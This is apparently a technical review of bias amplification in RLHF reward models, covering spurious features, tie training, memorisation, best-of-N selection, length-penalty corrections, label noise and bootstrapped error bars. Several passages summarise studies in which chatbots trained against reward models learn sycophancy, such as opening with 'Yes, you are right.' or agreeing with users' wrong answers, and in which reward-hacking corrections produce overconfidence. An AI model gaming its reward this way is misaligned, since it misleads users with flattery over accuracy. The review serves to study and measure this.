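Injected pairs isolate the feature, but in natural data a feature often comes with better content. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) simulated this with 1,727 questions in which the user suggests the correct answer but expresses doubt. The researchers put "Yes, you are right." in front of the chosen response with probability 80%, and otherwise in front of the rejected one. The marginal label effect of the phrase is therefore ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. The conditional effect is zero, because they added the phrase after correctness had decided the winner.

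They trained a chatbot against the resulting reward model and sampled 50 answers to each test prompt. For 92.67% of the prompts, all 50 answers contained the phrase. They also trained reward models with a penalty that makes the scores of responses with and without the phrase more alike. This lowered that share to 62.64%, or to 19.78% when they applied the penalty separately to chosen and rejected responses. The reward for the phrase clearly influenced the chatbot, but they didn't report how large it was.

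Even a reward of 1.39, equal to the marginal label effect, could have produced the 92.67%. With that reward and a penalty strength $\beta$ of 0.1, if a chatbot uses the phrase in 80% of its answers before training, the ideal trained policy uses it with odds of about 4 million to 1. It's also debatable whether the experiment concerns sycophancy, since the user's suggestion was always correct.

In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) did measure margins. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model. A response's reward is the change in its log-probability, as with Zephyr, but multiplied by a constant. Because DPO applies the Bradley–Terry loss to these rewards, the margins are on the same scale as those of an ordinary reward model.

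In one of their tasks, each pair had a safe response that always won and an unsafe one that always lost. They inserted zero to eight blue diamond emojis into each response, so that the safe one had more diamonds in 97.5% of pairs. The marginal label effect of having more diamonds is 3.66, while the effect with safety held fixed is zero. They trained Llama 3.2 1B on 5,000 pairs and then compared safe responses with and without their diamonds. The average squared margin was 20.69, or a typical margin of about 4.5.

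Whether this is amplification depends on which label effect the margin is compared with. Removing the diamonds doesn't change the safety of the response, so the matching label effect is zero, and the model has a strong preference that isn't in the labelling rule. But the margin isn't excessive compared with the marginal effect of 3.66. If every diamond counts equally, a margin of 4.5 is about 0.77 per diamond, or 2.6 for the 3.3 extra diamonds in an average training pair.

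This is probably because the model had trouble recognising safety. It ranked 96.1% of new pairs correctly when the diamonds followed the training pattern, but only 71.1% when they were unrelated to safety. The diamonds are useful evidence to a model that often can't identify the safe response.

A second task used descriptions of hotels. The better hotel depended on price, distance, star rating and a random amount that the model couldn't see. Seven other details, such as the age of the building and the size of the lobby, followed the hotel's true quality 85% of the time. When Moya, Matlia and colleagues changed only these seven details, the average squared margin was 27.38, or a typical margin of about 5.2. A faithful model would also show some of this margin, because the details followed the hotel's full quality, including the hidden amount, and so carried information about the winner that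 price, distance and stars did not.

### Reliance that more data doesn't remove

The emoji and hotel experiments build on a theory from Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*. They divide features into causal ones, which determine quality, and spurious ones, which don't affect the raters when the causal ones are fixed. For a reward that is a weighted sum of features and has small margins, the weights that minimise the loss satisfy

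$$\Sigma\,\theta = 2\mu$$

Here DPO's scaling constant is 1. $\theta$ contains the weights, $\mu$ contains the average difference in each feature between the chosen and rejected responses, and $\Sigma$ contains the average products of these differences.

There is a proof that spurious features generally receive non-zero weight if chosen responses have more or less of the spurious feature on average than rejected ones, or if the spurious feature is correlated with a causal one. In the second case, some of the causal feature's weight goes to the spurious feature.

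The word "generally" matters here. Suppose raters care only about accuracy, with an effect of 0.4, and that the list response is the more accurate one in 70% of mixed pairs. Lists then win about 54% of the time, and the equations are

$$\theta_{\text{acc}} + 0.4\,\theta_{\text{list}} = 0.40, \qquad 0.4\,\theta_{\text{acc}} + \theta_{\text{list}} = 0.16$$

The solution is 0.40 for accuracy and 0 for lists, although both conditions of the theorem hold. The two contributions cancel because accuracy fully explains why lists win. If lists had won 56% of the time, the right-hand side of the second equation would be 0.24 and the list weight would be about 0.10. If instead the model couldn't recognise accuracy, the first equation and the accuracy term in the second would drop out, and the list weight would be 0.16.

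With unlimited data, this kind of model gives weight to a list only when the list helps predict the label beyond what the model's other features provide. Moya and colleagues stress that more data from the same source won't remove this reliance. In their experiments with small neural networks, accuracy stayed at about 25% when they reversed the correlation at test time, even as they added training data. If amplification shrinks as the training set grows, overfitting is a plausible cause, whereas amplification that persists points to something the model can't detect or to the form of the model itself.

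Their remedy is tie training. They add pairs of equally good responses that differ in the spurious feature, and choose the winner at random. In the simplest case, the spurious weight shrinks by at least the factor

$$\frac{\alpha\lambda}{\alpha\lambda + (1-\alpha)s}$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of ordinary pairs, and $\lambda$ and $s$ are the average squared differences in the feature in ordinary pairs and ties. If a quarter of the pairs are ties and $s$ equals $\lambda$, the weight falls to at most 75% of its old value. If $s$ is five times as large, it falls to at most 37.5%.

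Ties affect the win rate by the same arithmetic as injected pairs. Adding 500 ties to the 1,000 mixed pairs of the running example lowers the list's win rate from 63.5% to 59%, so the marginal label effect falls too. A drop in the model effect after training on ties is therefore not evidence that the original model amplified the feature. The pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues added lower the win rate more than the same number of ties would, because the version with the feature lost in every added pair.

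In *Selective Tie Learning*, adding 2,000 ties lowered the average squared margin from 20.69 to 0.70 for emojis and from 27.38 to 0.48 for hotels. The paper also shows which ties are most useful. Averaged over its two possible labels, a tie changes the margin with a force of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\tanh\!\left(\tfrac{m}{2}\right)$$

where $m$ is the current margin. The force is zero when the model is already indifferent and about 0.38 when the margin is 2. Choosing the 500 ties with the largest margins raised accuracy on hotels with reversed details to 92.1%, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ties. Researchers shouldn't reuse ties chosen in this way to measure the model effect, because they would overestimate it.

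Accuracy can also be a misleading measure of how much a model relies on a feature. When *Selective Tie Learning* continued training an existing emoji model with all 2,000 ties, the model's accuracy on pairs with unrelated diamonds rose from 71.1% to 81.7%, but the average squared margin also rose, from 20.69 to 24.65. In the earlier paper's hotel experiment, the tie-trained model scored 82.85% when the correlation was suppressed and 86.70% when it was reversed. A model that ignored the spurious details should do about equally well on both, so the ties may have made the model slightly prefer details that had been associated with worse hotels.

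Making ties requires knowing which responses are equally good. A commenter on *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a LessWrong post about the work, pointed out that developers can only match responses on the best measure of quality they have. One of the researchers agreed that tie training can't correct errors in that measure.

### The earlier experiment with images

The fullest use of this design is an older study of image classification. Hall and colleagues trained classifiers to sort images into a positive and a negative class, and inverted some of the images to create an easily recognised feature. The content of each image still determined its class, but they inverted positive images with probability $1/2 - \epsilon$ and negative ones with probability $1/2 + \epsilon$. At $\epsilon = 0.3$, 80% of inverted images were negative, which is a marginal label effect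 of 1.39.

They varied $\epsilon$ from 0 to 1/2 and trained 20 models at each setting. Amplification was zero when inversion was unrelated to the class, and it generally grew with $\epsilon$ until the bias was almost complete. On simple pictures of clothing, it returned to zero at $\epsilon = 1/2$, partly because it was measured from the models' best guesses, and a prediction rate can't exceed 100%. Reward margins don't have this limit.

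As model capacity increased, amplification first fell and then rose. Hall and colleagues suggest that small models rely on inversion because they can't recognise much else, while large ones use it to become more confident in what they already recognise. Minimising amplification took more than twice as much regularisation (a penalty on large weights) as maximising accuracy, so tuning for accuracy alone would have left some avoidable amplification. Amplification was only weakly related to overconfidence. The two rose together among large models, but amplification fell as overconfidence rose among small ones. Very small training sets produced little amplification, perhaps because the models overfitted and never learned the bias.

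Amplification was strongest early in training and declined as the models learned to recognise the content. Hall and colleagues then swapped the roles, making inversion the thing to predict and content the biased feature, and the models weakened the bias early in training instead. They also blended two images, one showing the class and the other the group, and varied how visible each was. The models weakened the bias when the group was hard to see and amplified it more and more once the group was more visible than the class.

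Experiments with reward models have repeated only parts of this. Zhang and colleagues varied the number of biased pairs, and Moya and colleagues varied the amount of data. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* compares correlations of 10% and 90% in DPO and two other training methods, none of which trains a separate reward model. *Selective Tie Learning* repeated its hotel task with Qwen3 4B, which relied on the spurious details more than the smaller Llama model did, but this was a single run and the two models come from different families. None of these studies plots a reward model's effect against several known label effects, or tracks the reward model's effect through training at a known label strength.

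### Artificial features and artificial raters

A blue diamond or a fixed opening phrase is much easier to detect than vagueness or flattery. If the results for images carry over to text, experiments with easily detected features will tend to find more amplification than natural features would produce. Researchers could test this by varying how easy the feature is to detect, for example by replacing the fixed phrase with many different ways of agreeing.

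Simulated raters are also too consistent. In the emoji task the safe response always won, and in the hotel task the better hotel always won by a clear distance. Training on labels that never disagree favors ever larger margins, so the typical margins of 4.5 and 5.2 may be partly due to this consistency. *ABC-Align* adds random errors to its true labels and describes about 30% of pairs as ambiguous, but at its settings these errors would reverse only about 2.5% of labels.

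Adding more random errors wouldn't fully solve this, because independent errors don't reproduce the systematic shifts that *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* describes. A simulation could include such shifts, but its designer would have to guess their size.

A compromise is to keep human labels but change a known share of them. Suppose people choose the response with a list in 55% of pairs where only one response has a list, and a researcher reverses a random tenth of the labels where the list lost. The list then wins 59.5% of the time. On the same held-out pairs, a reward model trained on the altered labels should give lists an average probability of winning that is 4.5 points higher than a model trained on the originals would. A larger rise would mean that the model amplified the added preference, even if nobody knows how much of the original 55% was due to the lists.

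## Does the answer depend on which responses are tested?

How much a reward model rewards a list can depend on the rest of the answer. Suppose it adds 0.2 points for a list in a short answer and 0.8 for one in a long answer. A test on short answers will then give a smaller model effect than a test on long ones. The label effect can vary in the same way, so comparing a model effect and a label effect measured on different sets of responses can make amplification appear where there is none, or hide it where it exists.

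### One reward model, two coefficients

Lamparth and colleagues make this precise with a quantity they call linear reliance. Let $\Phi$ be the list of a response's feature values, $R$ its reward and $\mu$ the distribution of test responses. Then

$$g = \big(\mathbb{E}_\mu[\Phi\Phi^\top]\big)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[\Phi R]$$

These are the coefficients of an ordinary least-squares regression of reward on the features, without an intercept. The matrix shows how often the features occur together, and the vector contains the average product of each feature and the reward. Both are averages over the test set, so $g$ can change when the test set changes, even if the reward model stays the same.

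Take the reward model above, and suppose that it gives nothing for length itself. The two features are having a list and being long, each coded as 1 or 0:

| Test set | List and long | List only | Long only | Neither | List coefficient | Length coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| B | 40% | 10% | 40% | 10% | 0.6 | 0.1 |

For set A, the formula comes down to

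$$0.5\,g_{\text{list}} + 0.25\,g_{\text{long}} = 0.25, \qquad 0.25\,g_{\text{list}} + 0.5\,g_{\text{long}} = 0.20$$

and for set B to

$$0.5\,g_{\text{list}} + 0.4\,g_{\text{long}} = 0.34, \qquad 0.4\,g_{\text{list}} + 0.8\,g_{\text{long}} = 0.32$$

Suppose this reward model is faithful, so the same regression on the labels' log-odds also gives 0.4 on set A and 0.6 on set B. An analyst who compares the label effect on set A with the model effect on set B will wrongly report that the model amplifies the effect of lists by 50%.

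If the reward were an exact weighted sum of the measured features, the coefficients would be the same on every set of responses. They differ when features interact (as they do here), when a feature's effect levels off, or when an unmeasured property accompanies the feature more often in one set than in another. All three problems probably affect reward models built from language models to some degree.

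### Four sets of responses

Analysts usually have four kinds of test set to choose from:

| Test set | Available labels | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | The labels used in training | The model has already seen them |
| Held-out pairs from the same source | Labels from the same process, unused in training | Other properties still accompany the feature |
| Counterfactual pairs | Usually none, unless the original judge was an AI that can be run again | Editing can produce responses unlike the originals |
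| Responses from a trained chatbot | None until someone collects them | The responses change with every round of training |

Held-out pairs are the best place to start, because only they have labels from the original process that the model hasn't seen. The analyst can estimate the label effect and the model effect on the same pairs, with the same controls. If the two effects match there but the model effect is larger on edited responses, the new responses or the editing may explain the difference. Without the held-out comparison, the analyst couldn't separate that explanation from ordinary amplification.

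The held-out pairs need to be separate from the training pairs. Several pairs can come from one ranking, and a random split of those pairs will put the same responses in both sets. Splitting by prompt prevents this. Splitting by rater also prevents the model from being tested on people whose tastes it has already learned.

A mismatch between training and test data can look like amplification. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), Seshadri, Singh and Elazar found that an image generator seemed to amplify the gender stereotypes about occupations in its training data, but that much of the apparent amplification came from differences between the training captions and the test prompts. Captions often stated a person's gender, while the prompts did not. A reward model study would make the same mistake if it measured the label effect on everyday questions and the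 model effect on, say, mathematics problems.

### What reward models memorise

Training pairs are plentiful and already labelled, but testing a reward model on them can mislead because the model may have memorised some of the labels. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) measured this memorisation. They trained reward models based on Llama 3.2 1B on 25 overlapping subsets of a data set, with each preference pair in 20 subsets and missing from the other five. A pair's counterfactual memorisation is the average probability that models trained on the pair gave to the preferred response, minus the average for models that weren't trained on it. If the averages are 0.9 and 0.4, for example, it is 0.5.

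Verhoeven and colleagues used two collections of human judgements. PRISM has about 57,900 pairs from some 1,400 people, who rated responses from 21 chatbots on a scale of 1 to 100. The English part of Community Alignment has about 137,000 pairs, in which people picked the best of four responses from a single language model. The researchers left out all of a person's pairs together to keep that person's preferences from leaking into the test.

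They then described the responses with 84 features, added information about the users and chatbots, and trained a small neural network to predict the reward models' performance from the differences between the two responses. They used Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features behind it, to calculate how much each group of features contributed. The second group in the table includes complying with a request, refusing it and adding disclaimers.

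| Feature group | Data set | Contribution on seen pairs | Contribution on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and complexity | PRISM | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| Length and complexity | Community Alignment | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Compliance and related behaviour | PRISM | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Compliance and related behaviour | Community Alignment | 0.03 | 0.07 |

(These are average sizes, ignoring sign. Some contributions in the same analysis reach 0.83, which is too large for a typical change in probability, so the units are probably standard deviations of each outcome.)

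Both groups contribute about twice as much on unseen pairs. The reward models tended to predict the label well on unseen pairs when the preferred response was the longer or more complex one. When it was the simpler one, they did much worse on unseen pairs but caught up after training on them. In PRISM, the pairs they predicted poorly when unseen but better when seen often had very brief preferred responses, sometimes a single word. The reward models also generalised easily to responses that complied with a request, but had to memorise cases where people preferred a refusal. In Community Alignment, differences in compliance were too rare for reliable estimates.

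Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that reward models "overgeneralize" simple features such as length and memorise the exceptions, but they didn't measure a label effect, so this is not yet evidence of amplification. Suppose raters choose the longer response 60% of the time and the reward model learns exactly that rate. On unseen pairs, it gives the preferred response a probability of 0.6 when the longer one won and 0.4 when the shorter one won. If it then memorises every label, both probabilities rise to about 1, an increase of about 0.4 for the first and 0.6 for the second. The exceptions therefore show more memorisation, even though the model didn't exaggerate the preference for length on unseen pairs.

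There are other reasons for caution. The experiments used three passes through the data to study memorisation, although one pass gave better accuracy on new pairs (65% against 63% on PRISM, and 72% against 69% on Community Alignment). A developer who stopped after one pass would probably see less memorisation. The estimates are also noisy, with five held-out runs per pair, and the Shapley values describe associations, not causes. However, a smaller set of runs with a 3-billion-parameter model gave similar results.

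Memorisation can nevertheless hide amplification on training pairs. Suppose again that raters choose the longer response 60% of the time, which is a log-odds of 0.41, but that the reward model gives longer responses an average probability of 75% on unseen pairs, or 1.10. It clearly amplifies length. On its training pairs, it has learned most of the labels, so it gives the longer response 97% where that response won and 10% where it lost. The average is

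$$0.6 \times 0.97 + 0.4 \times 0.10 = 0.622$$

or about 0.50 in log-odds. An analyst who used only the training pairs would find a nearly faithful model. With perfect memorisation, the average would be exactly 60%, whatever the model does with new responses.

Held-out pairs can also mislead for features other than length. In PRISM, the most important predictor of memorisation was which chatbot had written the responses, and the reward models strongly preferred some chatbots' writing. If a favoured chatbot uses many lists, lists will seem to earn a high reward on held-out pairs from the same 21 chatbots, but the effect could be quite different on responses from a new chatbot. In Community Alignment, the reward models seem to have memorised pairs from people with less education, nearly all of whom joined in a second wave of recruitment. An analyst can check for this by also holding out a whole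 chatbot or a whole group of raters.

### When a chatbot trains against the reward model

The last row of the table of test sets differs from the others because the reward model helps determine which responses are in the set. Training can make a feature far more common than you would expect from the raters' choices, even if the reward model is faithful.

Shapira and colleagues prove an exact formula for this change. Let $f$ be 1 if a response has the feature and 0 otherwise, and let $\beta$ be the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting chatbot. (They write the formula with the inverse of this $\beta$.) For a given prompt, the ideal trained policy changes the feature's frequency by

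$$\frac{\text{Cov}_{\text{start}}\big(f,\; e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{start}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}$$

The covariance is computed over the starting chatbot's responses. The feature becomes more common whenever it is positively correlated with $e^{r/\beta}$ in these responses, whether the reward came from faithful learning or from an error.

In the earlier example, the faithful model's 0.14 for a list raised the share of answers with lists from 20% to about 50%. The covariance in that case is about 0.49 and the denominator about 1.61, which gives the same 30-point rise. With the same penalty, a chatbot that starts at 1% would reach only about 4%. The same faithful model can therefore produce very different changes depending on the starting chatbot and the penalty, which are both unrelated to the labels.

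Even the direction of change can depend on the strength of the penalty. Suppose every response that agrees with the user scores 1, while 90% of corrections score 0 and 10% score 3. The average reward is 0.7 higher for agreement than for corrections. If half of the starting responses agree, training with $\beta = 2$ raises that share to about 55%, but training with $\beta = 0.5$ lowers it to about 15%, because the weaker penalty lets training shift much more probability to the few corrections that score 3. Shapira and colleagues use an example of this kind to show that the average reward gap predicts the direction only when optimisation is weak.

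Their result for best-of-N selection has a similar form. If $U(y)$ is the share of the starting chatbot's responses that score no higher than $y$, selecting the best of $N$ changes the feature's frequency by

$$N\,\text{Cov}_{\text{start}}\big(f,\; U(y)^{N-1}\big)$$

This formula depends only on the ranking. If all answers to a prompt are otherwise equal and 20% have lists, the faithful model will pick a list whenever any of the $N$ candidates has one. That happens 59% of the time with four candidates and 97% of the time with 16. But if other qualities, unrelated to lists, add normally distributed variation to the scores with a standard deviation of 1, the same list effect of 0.14 raises the share of picks with lists only to about 24% with 16 candidates.

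Shapira and colleagues tested the theory on questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a correct one. For each prompt, they instructed a language model to write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. They scored these with three public reward models of roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on about 30% to 40% of prompts. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

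They then sampled responses from a different chatbot and selected the best of $N$. As $N$ grew, the selected responses became more sycophantic on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and less sycophantic on the others. The gap was measured on one model's responses and the drift appeared in another's, so the direction of a reward model's preference seems to carry over to some extent between sets of responses. The paper also compares a published chatbot trained by reinforcement learning with its starting version and finds more sycophancy after training. That chatbot wasn't trained for this experiment, so its change may not reflect the three reward models tested.

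The raters behind each reward model may have favoured agreement just as strongly on the same prompts, so the 30% to 40% figure doesn't measure how often reward models amplify that preference. Shapira and colleagues also point out that the two sets of instructions may have produced different styles, such as a more encouraging tone in the agreeing responses, and that they didn't control for length.

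The difference between the two kinds of amplification matters when choosing a remedy. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from making it more common than in the starting chatbot. In their formula, the penalty is

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \beta \ln \frac{\mathbb{E}[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{agrees}]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{corrects}]}\right\}$$

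In the running example, with lists again unrelated to the rest of the reward, the same formula gives the faithful model a penalty of 0.14 for lists, which removes the raters' whole preference for them. The model that adds 0.5 gets a penalty of 0.5. Correcting only its amplification would remove the excess of 0.36 and leave the raters' 0.14. A developer who wants no increase in sycophancy may well prefer the full penalty, but that penalty makes the reward model less faithful to its labels.

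### Why a fixed test can't certify a correction

If a developer subtracts the measured length effect from a reward model's scores, the corrected scores will, by construction, have zero linear reliance on length for the responses used to estimate that effect. Lamparth and colleagues prove that finding zero linear reliance on any fixed set of responses cannot establish that the correction will work in training.

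They distinguish four possible results of training a chatbot on the corrected reward. Its true quality may improve, with or without a shift in one of its other spurious features. Quality may also fail to improve while another spurious feature shifts, which they call bias substitution, or fall with no such shift, which they call overcorrection. Their theorem states that all four can occur with the same test responses, reward model, correction, true reward and penalty strength, when only the starting chatbot differs. Ranking accuracy, win rates and regression coefficients on those test responses are identical in all four cases, even if the tester knows the true quality of every response.

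Suppose one chatbot's short answers are sometimes hedged and sometimes confident, while another's are nearly always confident. A penalty on length will push the second chatbot towards confidence much more than the first. A benchmark made from other models' responses contains no information about this difference.

The theorem assumes that training reaches the ideal policy for the given penalty and that none of the measured features duplicates another. The proof constructs its four cases in a simple setting with linear rewards and normally distributed features, and it keeps the test set fixed while the starting chatbot changes. It shows that such cases exist, but not that they are common. The comparison on held-out pairs can still show that a reward model amplifies a feature relative to its labels on those pairs, but not what a chatbot will do after someone corrects the reward.

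There is some evidence that the problem occurs in practice. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B against a Skywork reward model with the length penalties of 0, 4 and 8 points per 100 tokens, using four random seeds for each. Between no penalty and the strongest one, these averages changed:

| Measure | No penalty | 8 points per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
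| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, and sycophancy didn't change significantly. Without a length penalty, training left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused both to shift. Hedging adds words and reward models often give it lower scores, which may be why the chatbot became more confident. This result would have passed the developer's usual check, which is whether responses got shorter. However, the penalties were fixed amounts, not estimates of the reward model's length effect, so a milder correction might have done less harm.

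They also re-examined a published method that estimates how reward varies with length and subtracts the trend. Across five reward models, the correction appeared successful on pooled AlpacaEval responses, where it reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Within individual prompts, it appeared to overcorrect the four most recent models, which ended up with negative correlations, three of them larger in size than before. On GSM8K mathematics problems, all five models ended up with positive correlations, and the correction appeared counterproductive for those same four, whose correlations were larger than before.

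A second theorem gives a sufficient test. The developer trains one chatbot on the original reward and another on the corrected one, then compares the true quality of their responses and the average level of every other spurious feature. This distinguishes the four results, but it requires a good measure of true quality and a list of the features that might shift. The effect can still move to a feature missing from the list. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections and found none with all of this evidence, although 12 came with reports of better quality in the trained chatbot.

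For practical use, they recommend best-of-N selection or a short training run with at least two different starting chatbots, while tracking length, confidence and sycophancy. If the original raters or the original AI judge also compare pairs of the resulting responses, the developer can use those labels to measure amplification on the responses that training favours.

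## How can noise, sampling and feature selection mislead?

Errors in the data can make amplification appear where there is none, or hide it where it exists, even when an analyst measures both effects on suitable responses and on the same scale. Raters record some choices wrongly, and a small sample can give an extreme result by chance. The direction of the error is often predictable.

### Wrong labels and majority votes

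Suppose raters prefer the list version of a response 80% of the time, but a random 20% of their labels record the opposite choice. The list version then wins 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the labels. If a developer collects three such labels per pair and keeps the majority choice, the list version wins about 76% of pairs.

| Labels | List wins | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Single votes, no errors | 80% | 1.39 |
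| Single votes, 20% reversed | 68% | 0.75 |
| Majority of three, 20% reversed | 75.8% | 1.14 |
| Majority of three, no errors | 89.6% | 2.15 |

A reward model that faithfully learns the noisy single votes adds 0.75 for a list, so it seems to have lost almost half of the preference when compared with careful single votes. A model that faithfully learns the noisy majorities adds 1.14, which looks about 50% too strong compared with the noisy single votes and too weak compared with the careful ones. Developers can avoid these errors by comparing the model with held-out labels produced by the same process as its training labels, errors included. They can also train on the share of votes instead of the majority winner. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes a version of the Bradley–Terry loss that does this, which would bring the effect in a faithful model back to 0.75.

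Someone who wants to know what the raters really prefer has to undo the errors. If a share $e$ of labels is wrong at random and the list wins a share $q$ of them, the true rate is

$$p = \frac{q - e}{1 - 2e}$$

which turns 68% back into 80%. A label regression can include $e$ as an extra parameter, and *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that such a model is correct when the errors are uniformly random. Real errors may not be. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) considers it more realistic that annotators disagree mostly on close comparisons. If raters in the running example reversed 30% of the choices that depend only on a list and 5% of those that depend only on accuracy, the list effect would fall from 0.14 to about 0.06, and the accuracy effect only from 1.24 to about 1.09. Another kind of noise shrinks every effect equally. *Repairing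 Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) simulates raters who behave as if all differences in quality were half as large, so that a 90% preference becomes 75%.

Asking raters to confirm their choices may not catch labeling errors. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose between responses and then explain their choices. In 200 trials, Wu secretly showed them the response they had rejected, and they failed to notice 91% of the time. Having raters judge a sample of pairs again from scratch is safer.

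Wu also trained reward models on HH-RLHF after randomly reversing between 0% and 50% of the labels. The average margin halved when 16.3% of labels were reversed for a small DeBERTa model, and when 32.6% were reversed for Gemma 2 2B. A faithful model's margins would have halved by the time 25% of labels were reversed, because that many reversals move every choice rate halfway to 50%. Gemma's margins therefore seem to have become too large for its noisy labels. DeBERTa's margins probably shrank more than the preferences in its labels did, since a faithful model's margins would halve at 16.3% only if typical choice rates were about 94%. Both figures come from fitted curves, and there were only three Gemma runs, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

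Accuracy is a poor indicator of these problems. DeBERTa still ranked more than 61% of pairs correctly with 30% of the labels reversed. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained with a quarter of its labels randomised averaged 80.4% on RewardBench, although that much noise would lower an 80% preference in the labels to 72.5%.

When Wu reversed half of the labels, they no longer favoured anything, including length. Yet the correlation between length and reward was 0.39, compared with 0.16 for clean labels. The preference for length must have come from somewhere other than the labels, although it may have been tiny in reward points. (The paper uses different symbols for the two correlations, so they may not be the same statistic.)

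*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* argues that collecting more votes reduces independent errors but not errors that raters share. Majority voting can enlarge a shared shift. If something raises each rater's chance of choosing a response from 50% to 53%, the chance that a majority of three chooses it rises from 50% to 54.5%.

### Ties and discarded pairs

Many data sets force raters to choose even when they see no difference. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, analysed what happens if raters then choose at random. In their model, a parameter $\theta \ge 1$ sets how readily raters see a tie. If the true difference between two responses is $\Delta$, the margin learned from forced choices is

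$$\hat\Delta = \Delta + \ln\frac{2\theta + (1+\theta^2)e^{-\Delta}}{1+\theta^2+2\theta e^{-\Delta}}$$

The second term always has the opposite sign to $\Delta$, so forced choices weaken the measured preference. Its size can't exceed $\ln\frac{1+\theta^2}{2\theta}$.

With $\theta = 3$ and a list worth 1 point, raters prefer the list in 47.5% of pairs, prefer the other response in 10.9% and call the rest ties. If raters have to choose, the list wins 68.3% of the time, and the label effect is 0.77. If the developer discards the ties instead, the list wins 81.3% of the remaining pairs, and the label effect is 1.47. An analyst who compares a reward model trained on the labels without ties with a benchmark from the forced-choice labels will report that the model almost doubled the preference.

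Discarding pairs on which raters disagree has a similar effect. Suppose three raters each independently choose the list with probability 60%, and the developer keeps only unanimous pairs. The list wins 0.216/(0.216 + 0.064), or 77%, of the remaining pairs. The filtering alone exactly triples the log-odds, from 0.41 to 1.22, with no contribution from the reward model.

Asking raters for a single winner among several good answers also hides how close the answers were. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) analysed data in which raters could accept several responses. For 79% of prompts, keeping only the winner would have discarded another response that a majority also accepted.

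In all these cases, the benchmark should follow the same rules for ties and disagreements as the training data. If the data still includes the ties, an analyst can instead fit a model that gives ties their own probability, such as the Rao–Kupper and Davidson models that *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) describes.

### When the detector misses lists

To estimate a feature's effect on the labels, a program or language model has to find the feature in thousands of natural responses, and it will miss some cases. Edited responses, by contrast, usually contain obvious lists.

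Suppose a data set has 1,000 pairs with one list, in which the list wins 65% of the time (0.62 in log-odds), and 1,000 pairs in which both responses have lists. A detector finds 80% of all lists, at random. It correctly identifies 800 of the mixed pairs, in which the list wins 520 times. In the other 1,000 pairs, it finds exactly one of the two lists 320 times. Those pairs look mixed but aren't, so the response with the detected list wins only half of them:

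$$\frac{520 + 160}{800 + 320} = 60.7\%$$

The measured label effect is 0.44 instead of 0.62. Suppose a faithful reward model adds 0.62 for a list. A test with edited responses will measure 0.62, and the analyst will report 42% amplification that came entirely from the detector.

Measuring both effects on the same natural pairs largely removes the error. The reward model's average margin across the 1,120 apparently mixed pairs would be 0.62 × 800/1,120, or about 0.44, the same as the label effect. Checking a sample of responses by hand also helps, because detectors seldom miss lists at random. If this detector missed mainly short lists that raters hardly noticed, the remaining pairs could overstate the average effect of a list.

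### How many pairs are enough?

With 100 pairs, a choice rate near 50% has a 95% confidence interval of about 10 percentage points either way, or 0.39 in log-odds. Narrowing it to 2 points either way takes about 2,400 pairs.

Controlling for other properties widens the interval further. Even with 1,000 pairs, the list effect of 0.14 in the running example has a 95% interval from −0.02 to 0.30, so we can't conclude from the labels alone that raters favour lists at all. But the reward model clearly amplifies lists. Its effect is 0.5, and if we treat that as exact, the difference of 0.36 has an interval from 0.20 to 0.52.

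The ratio is much less informative than the difference. Its estimate is 3.5, but it would be about 1.7 if the true label effect were 0.30, and it has no upper limit because the label effect could be zero. Saying that the reward model "amplifies lists 3.5 times" therefore implies too much precision. Reporting the difference and its interval alongside any ratio avoids this problem.

Those intervals assume that the pairs are independent, but pairs from the same prompt often aren't. The 36 pairs from a ranking of nine responses, for example, all involve the same nine texts. If the errors of any two pairs from one prompt have a correlation of 0.1, the interval should be about 2.1 times as wide as the simple formula gives. Resampling by prompt (a form of bootstrapping) allows for this:

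1. Draw prompts at random with replacement, until there are as many as in the original data.
2. Take all the pairs belonging to each drawn prompt.
3. Recalculate the label effect, the model effect and the calibration slope, then the difference between the two effects.
4. Repeat this perhaps 1,000 times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

Both effects come from the same pairs each time, so the interval also reflects any errors they share. *Directional Bias Amplification* recommends bootstrapping even for a deterministic model, because the test set is only a sample. Of the 48 fairness papers it surveyed, 25 reported results without error bars.

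### One training run or several?

Bootstrapping doesn't show how the result would change if the developer retrained the reward model with a different random seed. This limitation matters for claims about a data set or training method, but not for claims about whether one finished model amplifies lists.

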